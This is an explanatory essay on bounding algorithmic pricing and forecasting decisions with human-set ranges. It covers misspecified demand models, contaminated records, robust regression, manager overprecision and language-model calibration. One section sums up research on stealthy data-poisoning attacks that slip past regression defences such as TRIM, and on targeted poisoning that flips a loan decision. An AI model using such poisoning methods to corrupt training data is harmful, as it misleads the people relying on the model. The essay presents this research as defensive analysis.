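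The software is most useful when the shop has tried very few prices. Suppose the shop had tried only $1, $5.50 and $10 with the exponential curve. The best of these, $5.50, earns 91% of the maximum, while the line recommends $5.26, which earns 93%. The range is then $1 to $10, so it doesn't exclude the recommended price. Chen and colleagues make the same point with a shop that has tried discounts of $10 and $20 when the best discount is $15.

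### Two peaks, and one bad record

Theorem 2 fails if the profit curve has two peaks. Suppose a product costs $1 and has 100 potential buyers, of whom 90 will pay up to $2 and 10 will pay up to $10. At $2 everybody buys and the shop makes $100. Above $2 only 10 buyers are left, and profit climbs from $20 at $3 to $90 at $10. A straight line fitted to demand at whole-dollar prices from $1 to $10 recommends $4.85, which earns $38.50. The person correctly picks $2 and allows $1 to $3. Clipping the recommendation to $3 cuts profit to $20, about half of what the shop would have made at $4.85, even though the allowed range contains the best price. Profit falls because the same 10 people buy at either price and pay less at $3.

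This danger is real because markets with distinct groups of customers are common. If observed profit falls and then rises again along the grid, a person has good reason not to clip. In this example, charging the best price tried would again have avoided the harm.

The other weakness is that the range comes from the same sales records as the line. Suppose the shop in the isoelastic example tried each price for eleven weeks, and in one of the $10 weeks, an entry of 10.00 lost its decimal point and became 1,000. Average weekly sales at $10 now appear to be 100 units instead of 10, and the apparent profit is $900 a week, far more than at any other price. The person's range becomes $9.10 to $10.

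The bad entry is only one of the 121 records used to fit the line, so it changes the software's recommendation only slightly, from $4.39 to $4.54, which still earns 69% of the maximum. Clipping raises the price to $9.10, which earns 39% of the maximum. A manager would probably notice an error this large, but the rule of picking the highest average does not include a check for one.

Chen and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that human knowledge is robust to bad data because it is relatively insensitive to particular data points. That is plausible for a range based on long experience, but here the range is more sensitive to individual data points than the line is, because it depends on a few local averages while the line depends on all the data. In the version of this case that Chen described to Rotman Insights Hub, the person instead based the range on "his or her own belief". Such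 a range is as safe from typing errors as the baker's, but Theorem 2 no longer guarantees that it will eventually contain the best price, since a belief doesn't automatically improve as sales records accumulate.

### Would a better model make the bound unnecessary?

Chen and colleagues mention that joining the observed points might fit better than a straight line, and they don't claim that the line is the best choice. The isoelastic example, where the records are correct, shows how much the choice of model matters. All the methods below use the same 11 averages.

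| Method | Recommended price | Share of maximum profit | Share after clipping to $1–$2.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $4.39 | 70% | 92% |
| Quadratic curve | $10.00 | 36% | 92% |
| Joining the observed points | $1.62 | 95% | 95% |
| Isoelastic curve | $2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Best price tried, with no model | $1.90 | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The quadratic does worst, although it is more flexible than the line and fits the records better overall. To follow the steep fall in sales at low prices, it bends so much that it rises again at high prices. It predicts sales of 120 units at $10, where the shop sold 10. A small increase in flexibility can therefore make a bound more valuable. With enough flexibility, or the right formula, the bound no longer affects the decision. But the shop may not know enough to choose the right formula, and joining the points is less reliable when the records are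 noisy, because it follows every random fluctuation.

A simpler precaution is to compare the model with the sales records before using it. At $4.60, near the model's recommended price, the line predicts more than four times the sales the shop has observed. Chen and colleagues assume that the person can't judge whether the model is misspecified, which is reasonable if the software shows only a price. If it also showed its predicted sales, the mistake would be easy to see.

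The shop could also keep the straight line and change the data used to fit it. Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, study a seller who charges the recommended price for a while, then a slightly different one, and refits the line using only sales at those two prices. Over a short enough price range, a demand curve is almost straight, so the new line has nearly the right slope near the current price. The next recommendation moves toward higher revenue, and the seller repeats the process there. Besbes and Zeevi prove that, for a broad class of demand curves, the price converges to the true optimum if the two test prices gradually move closer together and the seller keeps each for long enough to average out the noise.

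Their proof concerns revenue, but the calculation is easy to repeat for the isoelastic example with its $1 cost. If there is no noise and the two test prices are very close, each recommendation is

next price = 0.75 × current price + $0.50.

Starting from $4.39, the software recommends $3.79, then $3.34, then $3.01. After ten rounds the price is $2.13, and it keeps falling towards $2. The model is as wrong as before, but the shop now uses it only for prices near the current one. In Besbes and Zeevi's simulations with exponential and logit (S-shaped) demand, a version that kept all the old data earned 92 to 97% of the best possible revenue over 1,000 periods when noise was low.

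But refitting doesn't always work. Besbes and Zeevi show that if the software can adjust only one of the line's two numbers, the price may settle at the wrong level or swing back and forth. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes a similar cycle for a monopolist who chooses between two lines, both of which understate how sensitive customers are to price. At the high price, sales are lower than either line predicts, which favours the line that leads to the low price. At the low price, sales are higher than predicted, which favours the other line again. The seller could easily mistake these swings for changes in the market.

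Repeated refitting also requires demand to stay the same through many price changes, and a bound that rules out some of those prices limits what the software can learn. Chen and colleagues consider retailers that can't change their prices often, and Cohen and colleagues note that firms commonly keep a new product's first price for a year or more. Each round uses two prices, so at one change a year the ten rounds in the example would take about 20 years, whereas the shop could switch to $1.90 as soon as its first experiment ended.

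## A forecast fitted to contaminated records

A straight-line model can give inaccurate results if some of the records it is fitted to are wrong, even when the true relationship is a straight line. The last case Chen and colleagues analyse is a forecast with this problem. They define the loss as the squared distance between the forecast and the true value.

A hypothetical supplier of bagged ice forecasts each day's demand from the temperature. On average, customers want 10 bags for every degree Celsius. The temperature varies between 10 and 20 degrees, so true demand runs from 100 to 200 bags. But on one day in ten, regardless of the temperature, a clerk adds another depot's 300 bags to the day's recorded total.

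### How wrong outcomes move the whole line

At any given temperature, nine records in ten average the true demand x*, and the remaining tenth average x* + 300. The average of all of them is

0.9x* + 0.1(x* + 300) = x* + 30.

Least squares fits averages, because the mean of a set of records is the number with the smallest total squared distance from them. Every average is 30 bags too high, so the fitted line has the right slope but is too high by the same amount everywhere. The supplier forecasts 130 bags for a 10-degree day and 230 for a 20-degree day.

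More data doesn't remove the shift. Because the number of bad entries varies by chance, the shift is typically between about 21 and 39 bags with 100 records, and between 29 and 31 bags with 10,000.

Let B be the error in a record, which is zero when the record is correct. Lemma 2 in the paper shows that, in general, the forecast approaches x* + E[B] as data accumulate, and the loss approaches E[B]², which is 900 here.

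The lemma's proof relies on two conditions that its statement leaves out. One is that the model includes a constant term, so that the line can move up without tilting. Without this term, the lemma can fail. If the supplier forces the line through zero, which seems reasonable because the true line passes through zero, the line can only get closer to the inflated records by becoming steeper. Its slope rises from 10 bags per degree to about 11.9, making the forecast 19 bags too high at 10 degrees and 39 too high at 20.

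The other condition is that the errors are unrelated to the covariates. A clerk's random mistakes may meet it, but the errors in another of Chen and colleagues' examples probably don't. When a shop runs out of stock, its sales understate demand, and it may replace the missing figure with a rough estimate. Shops run out mostly on busy days, so errors in these estimates would change the slope of the fitted line as well as its height.

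### How low a cap can go

If the manager caps the forecast at U and the cap binds, the error changes from 30 to the distance between U and x*. This is no worse than before as long as U is at least x* − 30. The condition is hardest to meet on the busiest days, when x* is 200, so a cap of 170 or more never increases the error at any temperature. Proposition 5 is the general version. If a share p of the records is too high by b, the cap is safe for every value of the covariates when

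U ≥ (highest true value) − pb.

The table shows the forecast error, in bags, for three caps. A minus sign means the forecast is too low. The last row assumes that all temperatures between 10 and 20 degrees are equally common.

| True demand | No cap | Cap of 180 | Cap of 170 | Cap of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 150 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 200 | 30 | −20 | −30 | −40 |
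| Average squared error | 900 | 567 | 540 | 573 |

A cap of 180 cuts the error on the hottest days from 30 bags to 20, while a cap of 160 raises it to 40. The cap of 160 still does more good than harm on average, as does any cap above 140. Proposition 5 is stricter because it rules out harm at every temperature.

None of these caps helps on a cold day. The forecast of 130 bags is 30 too high, but a cap corrects only extreme forecasts, and 130 is an ordinary number.

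The manager also can't work out the figure of 170 without knowing that the forecasts are 30 bags too high. A manager who knew that would subtract 30 from every forecast and remove the error. If the records were correct, a cap of 170 would make forecasts for the hottest days up to 30 bags too low. The manager can more easily know that true demand never exceeds 200, and a cap of 200 lowers the average squared error to 720. The main use of Proposition 5 is therefore to show that such a cap can be somewhat too low and still do no harm.

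This reassurance holds only if the errors are unrelated to the temperature. Suppose half the days are at 10 degrees and half at 20, and the clerk makes the mistake on one cold day in five and never on a hot day. The average error is still 30 bags, but the supplier now forecasts 160 bags for cold days, which is 60 too many, and 200 for hot days, which is correct. A cap of 170 doesn't change the cold-day forecast, but it lowers the correct hot-day forecast by 30 bags.

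Theorem 3 extends the result to a range with a floor, for a manager who doesn't know whether the records are too high or too low on average. The range is safe if the cap is at least the highest true value minus |E[B]| and the floor is at most the lowest true value plus |E[B]|. In the ice example, this allows a range as narrow as 130 to 170. Chen and colleagues suggest that a floor is more likely to help when the average error is large, even if the errors are all upward. But if the errors in the ice example are all upward, a floor that meets the condition never binds, because no forecast is below 130. The floor helps only if the average error is downward.

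If upward and downward errors cancel out, so that E[B] is zero, the forecast is right in the long run. The theorem then allows only a range that contains every true value.

### Repairing the fit itself

A cap changes the forecast after the supplier has fitted the line, while *robust regression* changes the fitting itself so that a few extreme records have little influence. One such method, TRIM, repeatedly picks out the records that the current line fits best and fits a new line to those.

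In the ice example, the least-squares line is 30 bags too high, so the correct records lie about 30 bags below it and the incorrect ones about 270 above it. If the supplier sets TRIM to drop a tenth of the records, and demand doesn't vary much from day to day at a given temperature, it drops the incorrect records. The line fitted to the remaining records is then right at every temperature. The forecast for a 10-degree day falls from 130 bags to 100. A single cap could lower it to 100 only by forecasting 100 bags for hot days too.

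Chen and colleagues acknowledge robust methods in a footnote but leave them out of their model. They argue that these methods usually need some information about the contamination, such as whether there is any, which the algorithm doesn't have in practice.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, note that most such defences for regression assume the user knows what share of the records is bad. They call this assumption unrealistic and warn that a wrong estimate can make the model worse. If the ice supplier told TRIM to drop only 5% of the records, half of the bad ones would remain, and the forecasts would still be about 16 bags too high.

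Guarantees for simpler methods need a similar assumption. *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Niss and Tewari, 2019) studies the trimmed mean, which drops an equal share of records from the top and bottom before averaging the rest. The guarantee holds only if the contaminated share is no larger than the share dropped at each end.

But the user often needs only a rough idea of the share, and some methods don't need even that. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ0 Minimization* (2020) also describes the share as typically unknown, but notes that estimators based on the median can tolerate outliers in nearly half the data. If the ice supplier's daily demand at a given temperature has a standard deviation of 10 bags, the median record for that temperature is about 1.4 bags too high, while the mean is 30 bags too high.

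*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) describes a general technique for adapting any robust method that needs a tight upper bound on the share of corrupt data, so that it achieves essentially the same accuracy without that bound.

*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) tested what happens when the user misjudges the share of corrupted data. With 20% of the data corrupted, most methods performed almost identically across assumed shares from 1% to 46%. One method did worse when the assumed share was too low, but not when it was too high. These experiments estimated averages, which is easier than fitting a regression line.

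Setting a human range also requires outside information about the highest and lowest true values. In some businesses, the share of bad records may be easier to estimate than those values. For example, Niss and Tewari cite a review that found careless answers in 1 to 30% of survey responses, most often 8 to 12%. A firm that forecasts from surveys could choose a method that tolerates 30%.

The difficulty described in the footnote is therefore real, but it isn't serious enough to justify leaving robust regression out of the comparison. Chen and colleagues show that a cap can improve on ordinary least squares, which is especially sensitive to wild records. When past data contain a few wild errors, a robust fit is usually a better remedy than a cap because it corrects ordinary forecasts as well as extreme ones.

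Robust regression fails if the clerk makes every record 30 bags too high. The least-squares forecasts are the same as when one record in ten was wrong, but no record stands out, so a robust method has nothing to drop. A cap of 200 works equally well in both cases.

### Limits computed from the records

A supplier could also let software compute the range from past outcomes. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* considers using the smallest and largest outcomes in the data as the limits. A single wrong record can then set a limit. The ice supplier's largest records are close to 500 bags, so the computed cap would be about 500. It would never take effect, because the highest forecast is 230.

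The same paper suggests ignoring a fixed number of the highest and lowest records. Ignoring the top and bottom 5% would still leave the ice supplier with a cap of about 450, because 10% of the records are inflated. Ignoring 15% at each end would give a useful range of about 117 to 194. But to choose 15% over 5%, the supplier has to know that more than 5% of the records may be wrong, and Chen and colleagues say this kind of information is missing.

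A range set by a manager is only as independent of the sales records as the manager's reasons for choosing it. A range based on how many bags the supplier's customers have room to store doesn't depend on the records. But a manager who has read the same faulty sales reports may set the cap at 500 because they remember a day with 480 bags.

### Records falsified on purpose

Someone who falsifies records can keep them inside any range the firm is known to use. Suppose an employee replaces three of the ice supplier's records in ten, chosen at random, with the figure 200. That figure isn't suspicious in itself, because it is normal for a hot day. The average record at true demand x* becomes 0.7x* + 60, so the supplier forecasts 130 bags for a 10-degree day and 200 for a 20-degree day. The cold-day error is as large as the one the careless clerk caused, but every record and forecast is within the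 range from 100 to 200. To stay inside the range, the employee has to falsify three times as many records to do the same damage on cold days.

Robust regression might still detect these records, because it compares each one with others from days of similar temperature, and 200 bags is unusual for a cold day. A more careful attacker would keep every false record close to the genuine ones for similar days. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues design attacks that balance damage against the risk of detection, and test them on four data sets, including loan interest rates and house prices. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not which defence the victim uses.

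The defences tested were TRIM and two other robust methods, Huber regression and SEVER. Against attacks designed with the most weight on staying hidden, most of these defences gave larger errors than using no defence. Methods like TRIM rely on false records being far from the line. When the false records are close to it, these methods remove genuine records instead, and the fit gets worse.

Each well-hidden false record does less damage, so the attacker needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think this is realistic when the data come from many identical sensors, which often share the same security flaw. They also propose a defence, BayesClean, which screens each record by how uncertain the model's prediction is at that point and doesn't require knowing the share of false records. It worked better than the earlier defences when the false records were well hidden and numerous.

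A human-set range doesn't detect any of this, but it limits the error to the width of the range, which is 100 bags here. This limit is useful if the supplier mainly fears a single ruinous order, but much less useful if the attacker would be satisfied with a small error every day.

Some attackers want to change only one decision. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with the training data to get their own loan approved. A permitted range does not prevent this, because "approve" and "reject" are both permitted answers. The paper measures how many training labels someone would have to change to reverse a particular decision. If a few are enough, the lender has a reason to check the decision by other means, and a rejected applicant has grounds to contest it.

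### Errors in the covariates

So far the sales figures were wrong and the temperatures were right. Suppose instead that the supplier records sales correctly but has an unreliable thermometer, whose errors average zero and have nothing to do with the true temperature. The highest readings then tend to come from days when the thermometer read too high. Sales on those days match the lower, true temperature, so demand seems to rise less steeply than it does. With one covariate and unlimited data, least squares gives

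estimated slope = true slope × V / (V + V′),

where V is the variance of the true temperature and V′ is the variance of the thermometer's errors. Lemma 3 is the version for several covariates. If β is the list of true coefficients, the estimate approaches

[I − (Σ₁ + Σ₂)⁻¹Σ₂]β.

Here I is the identity matrix, Σ₁ is the matrix of average products of the true covariates, and Σ₂ is the corresponding matrix for their errors. The estimate is correct only if Σ₂β is zero, which means the errors never affect the forecast.

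If the thermometer's errors have a quarter of the temperature's variance, the fitted slope falls from 10 bags per degree to 8. The line still passes through the average day, with 150 bags at 15 degrees. When a new reading is accurate, the supplier forecasts 110 bags at 10 degrees, which is 10 too many, and 190 at 20 degrees, which is 10 too few.

Chen and colleagues suggest that Theorem 3's conditions apply similarly to this bias. But a cap doesn't help in this example. The forecasts for hot days are already too low, so any cap that binds on them makes them worse. The flatter line may not be a fault. If the supplier keeps using the unreliable thermometer, it is the best straight-line forecast available, because it allows for extreme readings probably being exaggerated. The line becomes a problem when the supplier buys a better thermometer and keeps the old model.

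The reverse can also happen, when the supplier fits the line to accurate temperatures but gets a wrong reading on the day of the forecast. Theorem 4 is about this kind of live data error. Suppose that, whatever the true covariates are, the error makes the forecast too high by at least b with a probability of at least p, and too low by at least b with a probability of at least p. Clipping then doesn't increase the average loss if

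U ≥ (highest true value) − b√(p/(1 − p)) and
L ≤ (lowest true value) + b√(p/(1 − p)).

The theorem as printed applies to no case because its assumptions contradict each other. It assumes that Σ₂β is zero, so that the fitted coefficients are right despite errors in the training covariates, but also that the same errors change the forecast by at least b. The proof still works if the supplier fitted the line to accurate covariates and the errors occur only in live use.

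Suppose the live reading is 3 degrees too high on one day in ten and 3 degrees too low equally often, and each error moves the forecast by 30 bags. The square root is then 1/3, so the cap can be as low as 190 and the floor as high as 110. On 80% of 20-degree days, the forecast of 200 is correct and a cap of 190 makes it 10 bags too low. On another 10%, the cap reduces an error of 30 bags to 10. The average squared error is 180 with or without the cap, so 190 is the break-even cap for such a day. Theorem 4, unlike Proposition 5, allows a cap that makes the forecast worse on most hot days if rarer, larger gains make up for it.

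Robust regression can't correct an error in live data, because the error isn't in the fitted line. The next table compares robust regression with a human-set range of 100 to 200 bags. The table assumes that robust regression drops the wild records, and that the fitted line is correct in the last two rows.

| Fault | Error with the range | Error with a robust fit |
|---|---|---|
| One past record in ten is 300 bags too high | 30 at 10 degrees, 0 at 20 degrees | About 0 |
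| Every past record is 30 bags too high | 30 at 10 degrees, 0 at 20 degrees | 30 |
| A missing reading counts as zero on a 20-degree day | 100, down from 200 | 200 |
| The reading is 3 degrees too high on a 15-degree day | 30 | 30 |

The supplier can use both, since one acts on the fit and the other on the forecast. Neither helps in the last row, where the reading is wrong but plausible, so the supplier would need a second source of information, such as an employee who has been outside.

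### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The Allegheny County hotline had this kind of fault, because wrong live inputs often produced plausible risk scores. Chen and colleagues cite the study of the hotline as evidence that people can improve on a faulty algorithm.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied decisions made from January 2015 to July 2016, before the county introduced the software, and from August 2016 to December 2017, when workers could see the scores. They left out calls with no score, calls the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation. This left 11,802 referrals, with 27,575 records of individual children. For each case they recalculated the score with corrected inputs and compared it with the score the worker had seen. Most of the displayed scores were equal or close to the recalculated scores.

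The workers did use the software. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but they chose different cases. Among cases that the correct score would have marked for mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers also didn't follow the score blindly. Among these high-risk cases, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score the screen showed, even when the part of the score that predicts removal from home was more than 12 points too low. The later investigations suggest that workers were also right to choose investigation more often when a displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low. Among the families investigated in this group, the county offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

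One weakness of this retrospective study is that the wrong scores were not assigned at random. Another is that some recalculated scores differed from the displayed ones because information about the case, such as the identity of the suspected perpetrator, had changed since the call. An investigation could itself uncover such facts and raise the recalculated score, which would make it look as if the worker had spotted an error. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered much less than the glitch.

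They also suggest why the workers did well. The workers could consult the county's records, which still held the correct values, and they had learned to make these decisions before there was a score. It isn't clear that people hired later, who had always worked with the software, would do as well.

The study supports the general idea that people can correct faulty recommendations, but it tested overrides. It provides no evidence about clipping, because nobody at the hotline set a highest or lowest acceptable score. The fault was also in the live inputs, so the study doesn't show how people cope with a model fitted to bad records.

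A bound could have done part of the workers' job only if it depended on the facts of each case. For example, the county might have set a minimum score for any family with a previous removal. But if the software had looked up that history through the same faulty queries, it would often have found a zero and not applied the minimum.

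## Finance chiefs' forecast ranges: how often people's bounds are right

Clipping is safe when the range contains the optimal decision, so its value depends on how well people set ranges. The mortgage company Freddie Mac once had a calculator on its website to help Americans decide whether to buy or rent a home. It accepted only forecasts of yearly house-price growth between 0 and 100%. According to *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010), average growth was below zero from the second quarter of 2007 to the first quarter of 2010, and fell as low as −12%, so anyone who foresaw the decline couldn't enter it. Freddie Mac changed the calculator in December 2010.

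Haran and colleagues use the calculator as an example of *overprecision*, or being too sure of knowing the truth. Researchers usually measure it by asking people for ranges with a stated confidence, such as 80%, and counting how many contain the true value. If far fewer than 80% do, the ranges are too narrow.

### Ten years of stock-market forecasts

In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey tested the forecast ranges of senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers of mid-size and large US companies. Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, Duke University asked executives to forecast the coming year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. They gave a best guess, a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding.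 The actual return should therefore have fallen between the low and high figures about 80% of the time, but it did so for 36.3% of the 13,346 ranges.

| Surveys | Return below the range | Return inside it | Return above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-judged ranges, for comparison | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| All 40 surveys | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| Calm markets, June 2003 to November 2006 | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
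| Quarters with above-median expected volatility | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |

These forecasts concern only 40 overlapping one-year returns, so a single crash could make hundreds of executives' ranges wrong at once. The standard error that allows for this is 7.8 percentage points, and the share of ranges that were right is still more than five standard errors below 80%. Usually only 5 to 8% of the people invited replied, but Ben-David and colleagues found no sign that executives who gave overly narrow ranges were more likely to answer. They also cite a survey of Japanese chief executives whose 80% ranges were right just as rarely.

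If forecast errors follow a normal distribution centred on the best guess, the executives' ranges would have to be about 2.7 times as wide to be right 80% of the time. An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side, while a range that is right 36% of the time extends only 0.47. Comparison with past returns gives a similar figure. The executives' average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of one-year returns between 1950 and 2011 spanned 42.2 points, or 2.9 times as much. The executives' best guesses had no detectable power to predict the market, so they had little reason to give a narrower range than past returns supported.

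The executives also forecast the returns on their own companies' projects, which a manager might predict better than the stock market. These ranges were also very narrow compared with how much their companies' returns had varied. Those who were most overprecise about the market tended to be overprecise about their own projects too.

Experience didn't help much either. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed individual executives through later surveys. After a return fell outside their range, executives widened their next range by only about 2 percentage points on average. They widened it by 3 points after their first miss and not at all by the ninth. From late 2011 to 2017, their 80% ranges contained the actual return 24% of the time.

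### A range for demand is not a range for the order

The executives were forecasting an outcome, but a bound has to contain the best decision, which can be very different from the outcome. Suppose the baker knows that tomorrow's demand for bread follows a normal distribution with an average of 100 loaves and an 80% chance of falling between 60 and 140. Skill can't narrow this range, because the remaining uncertainty is due to chance, but the best order is still a single number that the baker can calculate.

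If turning away a customer costs three times as much as wasting a loaf, the best order is the one with a 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, chance of meeting all demand, which is 121 loaves. If turning away a customer costs 19 times as much, that chance rises to 95% and the best order to 151 loaves, which is outside the range from 60 to 140. Limiting orders to this range would then make every order at least 11 loaves too small, even though the range is perfectly judged as a forecast of demand.

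The 36% figure therefore doesn't measure how often managers' bounds contain the best decision. That is much harder to measure because nobody observes the best decision directly. A field experiment such as the online retailer Zalando's can, however, compare managers' prices with an algorithm's.

Overprecision about outcomes affects decisions. *Overconfidence in newsvendor orders* (2013) reports experiments in which people ordered stock for uncertain demand, and attributes almost a third of their ordering mistakes to overprecision. Their orders were less biased when the researchers used a technique that reduced their overprecision.

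It may be better to ask a manager only about demand and leave the order to software. *Managerial Insight and "Optimal" Algorithms* proposes a method called FIND, which uses a manager's past forecasts to turn a single new estimate into a probability distribution of demand. Software can then calculate the best order, as in the bakery. In eight experiments, FIND did better than every other ordering method considered.

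### How often a cap has to be right

Even a cap that is often wrong can be useful. Suppose a rule recommends the optimal decision on 95% of days and overshoots it by 10 units on the other 5%. Its average squared error is 0.05 × 10², or 5. Suppose also that a manager's cap is 2 units above the optimum when it is right and 3 units below when it is wrong. Whether the cap is right is independent of the rule's errors.

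When the cap is right, it binds only on the bad days and cuts their error from 10 units to 2. When it is wrong, it binds every day, and the error is always 3. If c is the share of days on which the cap is right, the average loss after clipping is

c × 0.05 × 2² + (1 − c) × 3² = 9 − 8.8c.

A cap that is right 80% of the time cuts the loss from 5 to about 2.0, while one that is right 36% of the time raises it to about 5.8. A cap breaks even when it is right about 45% of the time (4/8.8).

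This figure depends heavily on how bad the rule's errors are compared with the manager's.

| Rule overshoots by 10 units on | Cap, when wrong, is too low by | Coverage needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of days | 2 units | None |
| 5% of days | 3 units | 45% |
| 5% of days | 5 units | 81% |
| 1% of days | 3 units | 89% |

In the top row, the cap helps even if it is wrong every day, because a constant error of 2 units adds up to less than an occasional error of 10. In the bottom row, the rule is so reliable that the manager has to be right nearly nine times in ten for the cap to help.

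The calculation for 36% also understates how well a cap works alone, because a cap is wrong only when the true value is above it. The executives' upper figures were high enough in 66.8% of cases, instead of the intended 90%. At that rate, the cap reduces the loss in the main example from 5 to about 3.1.

If the manager adds a floor that is right as often as the executives' lower figures, it is too high on another 30.5% of days. If it is also off by 3 units on those days, the total loss rises to at least 5.8, and the manager would do better without any limits. The rule in this example never recommends too little, so the floor has no errors to correct. A manager who knows that the software errs mainly in one direction should therefore set a limit only on that side.

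### Methods that produce better ranges

Some researchers have tried asking for each end of the range separately instead of asking for the whole range. Haran and colleagues describe the resulting improvement in earlier research as modest. The survey of finance chiefs already asked for the two ends separately, so doing this isn't enough to make the bounds reliable.

Their own method, Subjective Probability Interval Estimates or SPIES, makes people consider every possible outcome. A computer divides the full range of outcomes into intervals, and the person gives each one a probability so that they add up to 100%. For tomorrow's demand, the baker might answer as follows.

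| Loaves | 40–60 | 60–80 | 80–100 | 100–120 | 120–140 | 140–160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 15% | 40% | 25% | 10% | 5% |

To get a 90% range, the computer starts with the most likely interval, 80 to 100, and repeatedly adds whichever neighbouring interval is more likely. Adding 100 to 120 brings the total to 65%, adding 60 to 80 brings it to 80%, and adding 120 to 140 brings it to 90%, which gives a range of 60 to 140. If the last interval would take the total past 90%, the computer adds only part of it.

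Haran and colleagues compared SPIES with asking directly for a 90% range in three experiments.

| What people estimated | Directly requested ranges that were right | SPIES ranges that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month later | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington a month later | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

The midpoints of the SPIES ranges were no closer to the truth than those from the direct question. The SPIES ranges were right more often mostly because they were wider. In the experiment on presidents, the average width was 36 years with SPIES and 18 with the direct question. Whoever designs the form also influences the bounds, since people in the Washington experiment gave wider ranges when the form divided the temperatures into coarser intervals.

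Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, doubt that filling in a probability for each listed outcome makes people less overconfident. They suggest that people may give some probability to outcomes they consider impossible, just because the form lists them. They too found wider ranges in most of the studies where they compared widths. But across ten studies, filling in the form usually made people more confident in their best guesses. In one study, football fans predicted a team's score. Fans who had filled in the form rated their chance of being within 5 points about 4 percentage points higher than fans who hadn't. On average, fans put this chance at about 60%, but their predictions were within 5 points 38% of the time.

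The objection matters less for clipping than for psychology, because a range protects against a bad recommendation if it contains the best decision, whatever the person who set it privately believes. Haran and colleagues had found that people who used SPIES gave wider ranges afterwards, even when answering the direct question. That effect would have been useful in training managers, but Hu and Simmons also failed to reproduce it.

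The opposite approach is to accept that people's ranges are too narrow and widen them using their past record. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, describe how to do this with a technique called *conformal prediction*. For each past range from L to U, with true value y, the score is

s = max(L − y, y − U).

If the true value was outside the range, the score is positive and equals the distance to the nearer end. For a target coverage of 80%, the method sorts the n past scores from lowest to highest, takes the one in position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up, and moves both ends of each new range outwards by that amount. With 19 past ranges, this is the 16th score. If the baker's 16th score is 15 loaves, a new range of 70 to 130 becomes 55 to 145. Provided that new cases resemble past ones, the adjusted ranges are right at least 80% of the time on average, whoever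 made the original ranges and however bad they were.

Correcting ranges for past errors can fail when conditions change. Boutros and colleagues report that in early 2008, none of the 280 finance chiefs surveyed gave a range that contained the following year's return. A correction based on the calm years before would probably have been far too small. Even "superforecasters", who are known for their past accuracy, can misjudge rapid change. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI then made on four benchmarks, compared with 24.6% from experts in the field.

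Conformal prediction also requires the true values, so the baker can use it for demand but not directly for the best order.

### Ranges from language models

A manager could ask an AI model for the range instead, but these models are overprecise too. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions about future quantities in the news, and let them search older articles first. The best model's ranges contained the true value 79.1% of the time, and the worst model's 61.5%. GPT-5.4's ranges did so 75% of the time when the instructions asked for a 90% range, and 68% when they gave no confidence level.

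Models did much worse on population statistics such as rates of illness and average salaries. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) found that their 95% ranges contained the true value 9 to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. More reasoning didn't reliably help, but conformal prediction brought the share close to 95% in most cases. Newer models have the same weakness. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of data analysis, GPT-6 Astra's 95% ranges for effect sizes contained the true value 46% of the time.

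Some of these results are better than the finance chiefs' and some are worse, but the questions differ too much for a fair comparison. A model's range, like a manager's, may allow the rule's mistakes if it is based on the same faulty records.

### Setting the range before seeing the recommendation

People's judgements often move towards a number they have just seen, which is called *anchoring*. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this in pathologists, who made one estimate alone and another after seeing an AI's suggestion. In the second estimate, they gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier figure and 0.44 to the AI's, and they gave the AI's figure more weight under time pressure. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people who had already made a forecast gave a weight of 0.65 to a recommendation from a company's AI system and 0.55 to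 one from a human expert.

Both experiments involved single estimates, and ranges may shift less. But even a moderate shift would make a bound much less protective. Suppose the baker would have set a cap of 140 loaves, but sees the recommendation first and moves the cap 40% of the way towards it. A recommendation of 400 loaves then leads to a cap of 244, and a recommendation of 4,000 leads to a cap of 1,684. Because the cap rises with the recommendation, there is no longer any limit on the possible error.

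Moving towards a recommendation can help. In the forecasting experiment, people's final forecasts were more accurate on average than their initial ones. But the baker can benefit from a good recommendation without changing the range, because clipping doesn't change recommendations that fall inside it. The baker should therefore write the range down before looking at the software's number.

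## The ski-rental problem: a guarantee that does not depend on knowing the answer

The guarantee for clipping holds only if the range contains the optimal decision, and people often set ranges that exclude it. But for some decisions, a person can limit the damage from a bad forecast without knowing the optimal decision. The standard example in computer science is the *ski-rental problem*.

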